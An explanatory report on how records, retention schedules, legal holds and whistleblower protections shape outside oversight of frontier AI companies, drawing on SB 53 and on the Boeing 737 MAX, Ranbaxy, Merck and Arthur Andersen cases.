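# Record-keeping and whistleblower channels in the external oversight of AI companies

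## Why outside oversight depends on records and insiders

External oversight of a company means that people outside it find out what it did and hold it accountable for the results. Regulators, courts and auditors do most of this work. They usually arrive after the event and know less about it than the staff who were there, so they rely mainly on the company's records (emails, minutes, test results and computer logs) and on employees who report what they saw.

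Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the companies training the most capable AI models know more than anyone else about what those models can do and what risks they carry. They compare these companies with tobacco and oil companies. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public campaigns stressed doubt, and the internal evidence came out only through litigation. Oil companies modelled global warming and then publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, and the case for oversight does not depend on those motives. Even an honest company knows things about its products that outsiders could not guess, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is honest without seeing some of the evidence.

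Governments can choose to start oversight earlier. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must give the regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing. The AI laws Kwon and Casper reviewed in January 2026 require far less while a model is still inside the company, so oversight depends more on what staff wrote down and what they are willing to report.

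### From event to accountability

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company tests a new model two weeks before its release, and the model gives detailed help with an attack that it should have refused to discuss. Seven things have to happen for that result to have any consequence outside the company.

1. Someone notices. The engineer has to read the output and see that it matters. Kwon and Casper add that an insider must also understand its significance to a regulator, which a technical specialist may not.

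2. Someone writes it down. A contemporaneous record is a note, message, log or minute that someone makes at the time of the event it describes, or very soon after. Investigators prize such records because the writer did not yet know how things would turn out and had less reason to shape the story. Boeing employees' messages about the 737 MAX airliner are a well-known example.

3. The company keeps the record. Most large companies have a retention schedule, a rule for how long each kind of record lasts before deletion. When a lawsuit or investigation looms, the company should issue a legal hold, an internal order to stop deleting records that may matter to it. According to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), a guide from a US legal research institute, the duty to preserve begins once an organisation reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well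 before anyone files a claim. A hold cannot bring back what the schedule has already erased, and staff may destroy papers as an inquiry approaches, as happened at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron.

4. Nobody alters the record. An edited score or a changed date can mislead more than a deletion does, because the reader sees no gap. Some companies therefore keep tamper-evident records, which they store in such a way that a reader can detect any later change.

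5. An outsider learns that the record exists. The test may have run on an internal system that no customer ever touched, under a project name that nobody outside has heard.

6. The outsider obtains it. The company hands the record over, a court or agency compels it to, or an employee brings a copy. The company may object that the document contains trade secrets or confidential legal advice, and the argument can take months.

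7. An authority acts. It needs people to read what arrives. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, cite about 24,980 tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its 2024 fiscal year, and critics who put the team that sifts them at 30 to 50 people. That is around 500 tips a head even at the upper figure. The authority also needs a rule to enforce. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any law.

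Every one of these steps can be fairly reliable and the whole still fail more often than it works. If each succeeds nine times in ten, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all seven succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

These figures are illustrative and show only how losses multiply. For the whole process to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98.5% of the time. If six steps stay at 90% but the chance that an outsider learns of the record falls to 20%, the total drops to about 11%. Perfecting any one of the other six steps would then raise the total only to about 12%, while restoring the weak one to 90% would bring it back to about 48%, so it makes sense to find the weakest step before spending money on the rest.

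In practice, though, the steps are not independent. A manager who fears how a test result would look in court may discourage written notes, shorten the retention period and tell the lawyers to resist every request, so one motive weakens several steps at once. Suppose that half of all problems arise in open companies, where each step works 99% of the time, and half in secretive ones, where each works 81% of the time. The average for a single step is still 90%. Problems come to light 93% of the time at the open companies and 23% of the time at the secretive ones, for an average of 58%. That is higher than the 48% for independent steps, but the failures are now concentrated in the companies that most need oversight.

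Success at one step can also hurt another. Easier access for investigators may leave them with less to read, because engineers who have seen colleagues' messages read aloud in court may write fewer of their own. Some failures are recoverable, though. If the log of the test is gone, the engineer who read it can still describe it.

### Why records and whistleblowers need each other

Nobody requests a record without some reason to think it exists. In US civil cases, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require a party requesting documents to "describe with reasonable particularity" what it wants (The Sedona Conference, 2021). The U.S. Court of International Trade's rules use the same wording and let the party describe either an item or a category of items. A lawyer can request a category of records, such as all the safety tests of a given model, without knowing what any test found, but must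 know that the model exists.

Regulators find it especially hard to learn about AI systems that a company uses only internally, for instance to write code or speed up research. Kwon and Casper, who study these systems, note that users complain about products on sale, researchers probe them and rivals compare them, but internal systems produce no such signals. One of their examples is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy obtain developers' code, training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), but only on request, and officials cannot send a request to a company if they do not know that the act applies to it. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years under such a law, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual public release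 would reveal it.

An insider can tell an agency which records to ask for without taking any files from the company. The name of a test, its date and where the results are stored are enough for an agency with the right powers to demand the original.

Evidence from other industries suggests that wrongdoing is often detected because staff report it. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2017 newspaper report in which employee tips accounted for nearly 40% of first detections of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for management review. Beri and Baker examined 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 and found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault. They drew their sample from lists of notable whistleblowers, so it leaves out people whose reports went nowhere and is weak evidence of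 how often reporting works. The SEC's own figure, that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders, is probably a safer guide.

Insiders also need records. Without documents, a report is one person's memory against the word of a company that holds the files and can choose what to quote from them. The company can also attack the person who made the report. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of their cases, usually alongside moral motives, which they found in at least 87%. A grudge does not make a report false, but the company can use it to draw attention away from what was reported. A dated log is much harder to discredit in this way. Records also help the whistleblower afterwards, because a good performance review from the month before the report makes a sudden dismissal for incompetence hard to explain.

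Kwon and Casper observe that whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports, even together, reveal failures but give regulators no view of normal operations, and that without this baseline an official may not recognise a worrying change.

### Whistleblowers, leakers and public critics

Katyal, following the researchers Marcia Miceli and Janet Near, defines a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. A leaker passes confidential information to someone with no authority to receive it, most often a journalist. The information need not concern wrongdoing and could be, for example, plans for an unreleased product. A public critic argues against the company openly and may reveal nothing secret. One person can fit more than one description.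 Chelsea Manning, who leaked classified US files to WikiLeaks, is also among Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers.

Whether the law protects people who disclose information depends mostly on what they disclosed and to whom. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for making the report. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on advanced AI, shows how narrow this protection can be. According to its text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the statute protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe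 that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute's transparency rules.

Journalists are not on that list. If the engineer in the example holds such a job and the danger is grave enough, this provision protects sending the failed test to the Attorney General but not to a newspaper. The immunity in federal trade-secret law does not cover publication either. As Katyal explains, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

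Some people also report internally at first and go outside later. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the last reports went outside. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects unclear evidence in some cases. An employee who tells a manager, gets no answer and then goes to a reporter may lose legal protection even if the message stays the same.

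### Who receives the evidence, and about whom

The outsiders who might receive a record or a report have different powers. Regulators can usually demand documents and impose penalties, within the limits of the statutes that created them. Prosecutors can seek search warrants and bring criminal charges, but they need evidence of a crime. Courts can order the parties to a case to produce documents and can punish those who refuse, but they act only on cases brought to them. Legislatures can call witnesses, and they can change the law if it doesn't cover the conduct. An external assessor is a person or body outside the company that examines its AI systems or safety practices. Assessors often work by agreement with the company, in which case they see only what the agreement allows. Journalists can't compel anyone to provide information, but they can publish, and a regulator or legislator may first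 learn from a news story that a record exists. Bommasani and colleagues count journalists, academics and civil society groups among those who often spot a technology's harms first.

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

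The company keeps the count of computing operations in its own files. Regulators who suspect that a company has crossed the threshold need its training records to be sure, but Kwon and Casper point out that they may lack the power to demand such information until they have established that the law covers the company. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of these definitions, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who meets them.

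## Notes and messages made at the time

If an investigator asks an engineer about a failed safety test two years later, the engineer may honestly give a wrong answer, because people fill gaps in their memory with what they learn afterwards, usually without noticing. A note written on the day of the test avoids this problem, and its date helps establish who knew what, and when. But the note may be hasty, partial or a joke, and its writer may have forgotten what it meant.

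### How US courts treat written evidence

In a US trial, the hearsay rule generally bars a party from using a statement made outside the courtroom, such as a note, to prove that the statement is true. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a note, so the jury has no good way to tell whether the writer was guessing, mistaken or lying. The rule has many exceptions, and two are important for company notes.

Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits records that an organisation keeps routinely. According to *§ 33.10 Business Records*, a legal reference text, the rule began as the common-law "shop book" rule. It applies to a record of an act, event, condition, opinion or diagnosis. Someone with first-hand knowledge must have written the record, or supplied the information, at or near the time. The organisation must have kept it in the course of a regular activity and must make such records as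 a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must normally confirm all this. A judge can still exclude a record whose source or method looks untrustworthy. The rationale is that staff employed to keep accurate records, for an employer who relies on them, have little reason to get them wrong.

A document does not qualify as a business record merely because a business produced it, according to law teaching notes from Indiana University. The log of a safety test that an AI company runs on every model would probably qualify. An engineer's late-night message to a friend on another team probably would not, because writing it was not part of anyone's routine work. The jury may still see the message. When the government or an injured person uses an employee's words against the employer, federal rules treat what the employee said about the job, while still employed, as the company's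 own statement, so the hearsay rule does not apply.

As printed in the U.S. Code (2011), Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, covers records of matters that a witness once knew about but now recalls too poorly to testify about fully and accurately. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their memory, and the record must accurately reflect what they knew. A lawyer may then read it aloud, but the jury receives the document itself only if the opposing side offers it. An engineer who can no longer remember the failed test could still have notes about it from a private notebook read to a jury.

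Missing records can be evidence too. Under Rule 803(7), as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Rule 803*, a party may use a gap in an organisation's records to show that something did not happen, provided that the organisation regularly kept records of that kind. If a company logs every safety test, a missing entry suggests that nobody ran the test, but a gap means very little if staff log tests only sometimes.

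These rules govern trials. An agency can open an inquiry, or a legislative committee can call a witness, based on a message that a court would not admit.

### ALCOA: the pharmaceutical standard

Drug manufacturing has the most explicit rules on what makes a record good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers' data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate, which the industry shortens to ALCOA. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) is non-binding guidance, but it links each of these five criteria to binding manufacturing regulations. The table applies the five criteria to an imaginary technician who weighs tablets that should be about 250 milligrams.

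| Requirement | An entry that meets it | An entry that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable: a reader can tell who did the work | The technician enters the weight under a personal login | The technician uses a login that the whole laboratory shares |
| Legible: a later reader can make it out | "251.3 mg", with one line through an earlier slip that is still readable | A figure scribbled over until nobody can read what was there |
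| Contemporaneous: recorded as the work happens | The technician records the weight at 10:42, as the balance settles | The technician copies the weight from a paper towel at the end of the shift |
| Original: the first record, or a true copy | The balance's own printout stays in the file | The technician types the figure into a spreadsheet and bins the printout |
| Accurate: true and complete | A failing weight of 231.0 mg stays in the file with the investigation into it | The technician weighs tablets until one passes and records only that one |

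The FDA forbids some practices that look harmless, such as copying figures from a scrap of paper into a notebook and throwing the scrap away. An inspector can then no longer check whether the two agree. If an instrument produces a file that an analyst can reprocess, the company has to keep the file, and a printout is not enough. The analyst could, for instance, redraw the baseline of a chart so that a peak looks smaller. A printout shows only one version and may omit the part of the chart where a contaminant would appear.

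The last row of the table describes what the FDA calls testing into compliance. In a subtler form, a company runs a real sample labeled as an equipment check and starts the official test only if that sample passes. The FDA says all data must stay in the record, including obvious errors and failing results. A company may exclude a result only for a documented scientific reason, and must keep the result and the reason together in the file.

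A record that satisfies all five requirements still needs context. The FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Companies must therefore keep whatever a reader would need to reconstruct the work, such as the time, the instrument and the identity of the sample. Similarly, an outsider can learn little from an AI safety score of "passed, 94%" without knowing the model version, the questions and the settings.

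### Boeing: messages about the 737 MAX

The best-known messages in recent corporate history would fail most of that standard if judged as technical records. They show how much people can learn from an informal record and how easily they can dispute its meaning.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. The original design allowed MCAS to activate only in sharp, high-speed turns that an ordinary passenger flight would not make, and Boeing described it that way in 2015 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need on a new model. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), whose facts Boeing accepted, the company later extended MCAS from speeds of about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8, nearly the aircraft's whole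 speed range. Boeing told the FAA staff who assess airworthiness about the change, but not the training group. That group had provisionally agreed in August 2016 that pilots who already flew the previous 737 needed only a few hours' training on a computer or tablet. Avoiding simulator training saved Boeing $243.6 million, by its own estimate.

On 15 November 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, was flying a simulator when MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. He messaged a colleague, Patrik Gustavsson, that it was "running rampant" and added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Gustavsson replied that it was not a lie, since nobody had told them. A week later Forkner proposed deleting a mention of MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, saying that it operated outside normal flight. The FAA agreed and published the report in July 2017 with no mention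 of MCAS.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing gave messages about the 737 MAX to the Justice Department in February 2019, according to the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz to Boeing CEO*, which includes an exchange from a Senate hearing that October. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA's parent department did not receive the messages until 17 October, about eight months after the Justice Department did. Fortune (2019) reported that Boeing had withheld them from the FAA because of the criminal investigation. FAA head Steve Dickson demanded an immediate explanation in a letter quoted in DW's *Boeing withheld worrying messages on 737 MAX* (2019).

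KPBS (2019) reported that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that he had known of the messages before the second crash. He told senators that he had relied on the company's lawyers to handle the matter and hadn't seen the details until recently. The lawyers were answering a criminal inquiry, not a request from the FAA. A document can therefore reach the top of a company without anyone there reading it as a safety warning.

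It is less clear that faster disclosure would have prevented the second crash. The Department of Justice states that the training group learned of the wider speed range soon after the first crash, so the messages would not have revealed the hazard itself. But the FAA would have learned from them that two Boeing pilots had discussed low-speed activation in 2016, which would have given it reason to doubt what the company was then saying. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing said in a presentation to the FAA that both sides had agreed to leave MCAS out of the training report, but did not mention the messages.

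The FAA was also slow to hand over its own files. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *In New Letter to Transportation Secretary Chao, Chair DeFazio Sharply Questions Why* (2019), the committee's chair complained that he had asked for emails on 1 April 2019 and that the agency had identified more than 500,000 but delivered a few hundred before 18 October. One email that arrived that day, which Forkner had sent to someone at the FAA almost three years earlier, in November 2016, described his work as "jedi-mind tricking regulators".

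In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the case in return for just over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The Justice Department gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure, and noted that the company's response had frustrated the first six months of the investigation. The department later declared that Boeing had breached the agreement, then settled with the company again in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge that November. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge from the victims' families in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*) and refused to rehear it in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

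Forkner was the only employee prosecutors charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022 after less than two hours. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* explains how the messages became less persuasive in court. A Boeing test pilot testified that Forkner had reported a simulator malfunction on that occasion, that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions the simulator was meant to reproduce, and that the fault was later fixed. On this account, Forkner had seen a glitch and joked about it. A senior engineer, David Loffing, testified that Forkner had phoned him afterwards and that he had confirmed the change to MCAS. The defence lawyer answered, "There is no record whatsoever of such a call." He could also show that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document with the old specification.

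The formal fault report and the outdated specification thus helped to outweigh a vivid message and a witness's memory. Exact dates and times can also fail to show what someone knew. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, puts senior managers' approval of the MCAS redesign at 8:00 a.m. on 30 March 2016. Forkner emailed the FAA at 11:16 the same morning to ask for MCAS to be removed from the pilots' manual. The committee had received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, but still could not determine whether he knew of the approval when he wrote.

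### Ranbaxy and Merck: analyses that stayed inside

Boeing's messages were casual remarks. At two drug companies, staff had carried out formal analyses of the very problem that outsiders later investigated.

Ranbaxy was an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Regulators approve generics largely on the manufacturer's own data, which should show that the copy acts like the original in the body and stays stable in storage. Dinesh Thakur, who managed information for Ranbaxy's research division, led an internal review that compared the company's statements to regulators with the evidence its laboratories had. His team found invented or unsupported data across many products and countries. His superior presented the results to members of the board, but the company did not correct its filings, and both men left. Thakur then wrote to the FDA,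 at first under a false name.

In the 2013 settlement, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges that included false statements to the FDA, and the company paid to resolve civil claims. The subsidiary admitted giving false dates for stability tests. These tests show how a drug ages, so a laboratory has to run them at set intervals over months, but Ranbaxy had run some of them within days of one another and long after the dates it reported. The numbers in such a file can look flawless, but the false dates violate the "contemporaneous" requirement and make the record worthless. Thakur had kept an honest record, made at the time, of the company's dishonest ones, and inspectors used it to decide where to look.

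Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because of heart attacks and strokes, in a case that did not involve invented data. The company had also tested the drug in older people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (2008), Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from patients' lawsuits to compare Merck's internal analyses of deaths in those trials with what it sent the FDA.

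The difference was in which deaths the company counted. An intention-to-treat analysis includes every death among the people assigned to a drug, even those who stopped taking it. An on-treatment analysis leaves out deaths that occur more than a short time after the last dose. Both methods are legitimate, but if a drug does lasting damage, or makes people ill enough to stop taking it, the on-treatment count can miss some of the harm. Psaty and Kronmal found that Merck's internal intention-to-treat analysis showed significantly more deaths on Vioxx than on placebo, while the company's safety report to the FDA used the on-treatment method, which made the difference look smaller. Merck disputed their account, and both men had consulted for lawyers suing the company. But Merck's own statisticians had written the internal analyses before anyone sued over them.

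Thakur's report reached the FDA while Ranbaxy was still selling its drugs. Researchers published the Merck analyses after Vioxx was off the market, so the documents could help explain what had happened but came too late to protect patients.

### How records fail at the start

Boeing, Ranbaxy and Merck all left records that outsiders could find. Often there are none, because people settle a matter by phone or in a corridor. Loffing's call is an example, if it took place as he described. The two engineers may not have meant to hide anything, since busy people rarely write minutes of a short conversation. But without a note, the only evidence years later was one man's recollection, which the other denied.

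Falsification is hard to spot from the file alone because the file looks complete. This is why the FDA pays so much attention to shared logins, blank forms and aborted test runs. For instance, the agency suggests bound notebooks with numbered pages, because an inspector can see at once if a page is missing.

Some companies route sensitive writing through lawyers. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Without it, managers who feared disclosure might never tell a lawyer about a danger, but companies can also abuse it. In its antitrust case over Google's search engine, the Justice Department accused Google of teaching staff to copy a lawyer into ordinary business emails and add a request for advice. The judge criticised the company's habits but did not penalise it for them. Copying in a lawyer does not by itself make an email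 privileged, but the company can still withhold the email, and the other side must then challenge the claim of privilege without having read it.

The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so an engineer must still answer questions about a failed test even after describing it in a privileged memo. Prosecutors can also make a company account for what it withholds. Boeing's agreement with the Department of Justice required the company to log anything it withheld as privileged and to bear the burden of justifying each claim.

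Many companies also train staff to be careful what they write. Part of this advice is sound. An engineer who writes "this will kill someone" about a minor fault can mislead a jury, and Forkner's jokes turned the public against him before a jury cleared him. But the advice can also lead staff to hide problems. When US road-safety officials investigated General Motors' faulty ignition switches, they found that the company had told engineers to avoid the word "defect" and to write that a part did not perform to design. A regulator who searches the company's emails for "defect" will miss problems described by engineers who followed that advice. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing staff similarly decided in June 2013 to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more certification work and more pilot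 training. The committee learned this from an email in which the staff explained their reasoning.

### Does disclosure make people write less?

Companies often argue that fear of disclosure stops staff from writing candid messages, which means colleagues miss warnings too. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the messages people decided not to send. The cases that become public are also a skewed sample, because they come from companies where somebody did write something down.

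Some of the better evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members once believed that no verbatim record of their debates would become public, and then had to accept that transcripts would be published after a delay of several years. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the discussions before and after the change. Less experienced members, who had the most reputation still to build, came better prepared and brought more data, but they also became less willing to challenge the chair's position. Hansen, McMahon and Prat judged the benefit to be larger than the harm. The effect on engineers' everyday messages may well be weaker, because these senior officials knew their words would be published, whereas an engineer's message has only a small chance of ever reaching a court.

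Aircraft makers have faced lawsuits after crashes for decades, but Boeing's staff still wrote freely about their doubts, their cost targets and their opinion of the regulator. Private notes and memos by senior figures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have also ended up in litigation. People write because they cannot build a complicated product without doing so. Legal exposure probably does change what they write, mostly in tone and in whether they send a message or make a phone call, but it appears to fall far short of stopping them from writing things down.

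A regulator need not rely on candour for the most important facts. Drug manufacturers must record each test as they perform it, whether or not the result embarrasses them, and must let inspectors read and copy the files. The FDA counts even an email that authorises the release of a batch as a record it may inspect. If a technician reports a rumour of falsified data, the company must investigate it fully within its documented quality system. An employee who is too nervous to write a frank message to a friend must still record a compulsory test result, because leaving it out is itself a violation.

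Mandatory record-keeping has drawbacks. Ranbaxy broke these rules, so they did not guarantee honest data, although they did give prosecutors specific false statements to charge. A regulator also has to decide in advance which facts matter, and the required forms don't record the unease that an engineer might confide to a colleague. Outsiders still depend on informal messages and on people willing to talk to learn about such concerns.

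Requiring a company to keep records is also not enough if it doesn't have to share them. In 2015, Boeing engineers recorded in their file on MCAS that when a test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation, the result was "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that engineers repeated this finding in six updates to the file up to 2018, and that Boeing never shared it with the FAA. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review that identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but concluded that the company had broken no rule.

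## How long records are kept and when deletion must stop

Boeing still had its file on MCAS when the House committee asked for it. Often, though, software deletes a record long before anyone asks for it, on a date someone chose years earlier with no intent to hide anything.

### How a retention schedule works

Records managers and lawyers usually write a company's retention schedule. They sort its records into classes, such as contracts, payroll files, test results and chat messages, and set how long to keep each class. For some classes the law sets a minimum. For the rest, the company weighs how long staff will need the records, and how long someone could still sue over them, against the cost and risk of keeping them. The schedule also has to state when each period starts. A seven-year period for a contract normally runs from the day the contract ends, while the period for a chat message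 runs from when someone sends it. When the period ends, software deletes the file or a contractor shreds the paper.

Records of the same event often fall into different classes. Suppose the AI company in the earlier example keeps test logs for two years and chat messages for 90 days. Six months after the failed test, an investigator could still read the score but not the conversation in which staff worked out what it meant. But copies sometimes remain after the scheduled deletion. Someone may have forwarded a message or saved it to a laptop, and a backup may keep it long after the main system deletes it.

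### Who stops the deletion

A legal hold overrides the retention schedule. A company must issue one once it has reason to expect litigation, and judges decide after the fact when that was. A subpoena or a lawyer's demand for compensation clearly triggers the duty, and a fatal accident usually does, but a single customer complaint usually does not. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex-discrimination case against a bank, Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled in 2003 that the duty had begun by April 2001. The employee did not file a formal charge until that August, but the duty began earlier because nearly everyone who dealt with her had already seen that she might sue.

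In-house lawyers normally run the hold. They decide which subjects and dates it covers, then work out which employees, known as custodians, are likely to have relevant records. They send each custodian a written notice of what to keep. The notice does not stop automatic deletion, so IT staff have to switch that off for the custodians' accounts and set aside any relevant backups. Personnel staff must also flag custodians who leave, or the company may wipe their laptops for the next user. The lawyers send reminders, check that people comply and lift the hold when the matter is over.

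Stopping deletion depends mostly on employees who have other work to do. UBS's lawyers told staff to keep their emails, but some staff deleted them anyway. In 2004, Judge Scheindlin held that lawyers must check that staff comply with a legal hold after announcing it, and she let the jury assume that the missing emails would have hurt the bank's case. The jury awarded the employee who had sued UBS about $29 million.

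A hold also protects only records relevant to disputes the company expects. If no outsider has heard of a failed safety test, the company has little reason to expect a lawsuit over it, so the test's records stay on the ordinary deletion schedule.

### How much evidence a delay destroys

A simple formula gives the earliest stretch of evidence lost:

L = max(0, D + H − R)

D is the time from the first relevant event to its discovery, H is the further delay before deletion stops, and R is the retention period. Deletion stops D + H after the first event, and by then all records older than R have been deleted. If R is at least as long as D + H, no relevant records are lost.

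Suppose the AI company keeps chats for 90 days, learns of harm from its model 200 days after the failed test, and takes another 10 days to stop deletion. Then L = 200 + 10 − 90 = 120 days. Messages from the first 120 days are gone, including those from the day of the test and from the release two weeks later. Deletion by age removes the earliest messages, which usually show who knew of a problem first. Only the later discussion survives, when people may already have been choosing their words carefully.

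An immediate hold on deletion would have reduced the loss only from 120 days of messages to 110, while keeping chats for 210 days would have prevented it. If the company had no reason to expect a dispute before day 200, it could lawfully delete the first 110 days of messages, and a court could fault it only for deleting the other 10 days' worth.

The formula assumes that someone made a record, that deletion follows the schedule and that no copy survives elsewhere. One air accident shows how well the formula can work and where it fails.

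### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries and the aircraft landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts meant to hold the plug in place.

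The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving audio began about 1 hour 20 minutes after the blowout. The crew noticed the emergency at once, so D was practically zero. With R at two hours and L at 1 hour 20 minutes, H must have been about 3 hours 20 minutes. The aircraft had landed within about 20 minutes of the blowout, which left the airline more than an hour and a half to save the recording. Under the airline's manual, pilots were to pull the recorder's circuit breaker, if possible, as soon as the aircraft was secure. They did not, and maintenance staff arrived too late. Without the audio, investigators could not establish why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to reach each other over the intercom.

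Boeing's factory lost more, because it kept its security video for 30 days. Workers had opened the plug by 18 September 2023 so that a contractor could repair some rivets, and someone had closed it by the following evening. The accident came 109 days after the opening, so even if deletion had stopped on the day of the accident, L would have been 109 − 30 = 79 days. The plug had been open for less than two days, so any footage of who opened or closed it had been deleted long before the accident.

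Boeing's procedures also required a removal record whenever workers disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for a quality inspection. Nobody created one, so no inspector checked the plug. Longer retention might have saved the video, but it could not have supplied this missing record. Investigators pieced together a timeline from badge logs, timecards, emails and text messages. A photograph texted at about 6:39 p.m. on 19 September showed the plug closed with no bolts in the three visible positions. This evidence narrowed the time of closing to a window of about an hour and a half, when nobody from the door team was on duty. The investigators still could not identify who closed it.

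Regulators could reduce the loss of cockpit recordings by having the recorder stopped sooner or by making it hold more. Stopping it sooner has worked poorly. In 2003 the FAA advised airlines to add switching off the recorder after a serious event to their checklists, but the NTSB still lists 22 investigations between June 2019 and February 2025 that were hampered by overwritten audio. Crews may also fail to see how serious an event was. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway and flew low over aircraft waiting there. The recording was overwritten before the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was.

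A longer recording helps even when people are slow to save it. Europe has required 25 hours of cockpit audio on large new aircraft since 2021, and Congress imposed the same minimum on new US airliners from May 2025, with older ones to follow by 2030. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the requirement to other newly built aircraft that must carry a recorder, and puts the extra cost at no more than about $5,209 per recorder. On flight 1282, a 25-hour recorder would have kept the audio from the whole flight with more than 21 hours to spare.

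### Arthur Andersen and the law that followed

No retention period protects records from people who decide to destroy them early. A retention policy can even supply the excuse.

Arthur Andersen was Enron's auditor when the energy company's accounts began to unravel in the autumn of 2001. The Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) describes what happened inside the firm. On 9 October, an in-house lawyer noted that an SEC investigation was highly probable. The next day, a partner told a training meeting that if documents were destroyed under the normal policy and someone sued the next day, "that's great". Managers then repeatedly reminded the Enron team to follow the retention policy, which called for discarding papers not needed for the final audit file. The policy also forbade destroying relevant material when litigation threatened. The shredding continued after the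 SEC wrote to Enron and stopped on 9 November, the day after Andersen received a subpoena. Prosecutors put the total at about two tons of paper, according to Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS's *Thumbs Up To Document Retention Policies In Arthur Andersen*.

A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 of corruptly persuading its staff to withhold or destroy documents. Prosecutors used that offence because federal law at the time punished someone who persuaded others to shred documents before a case began, but did not clearly punish someone who shredded them alone.

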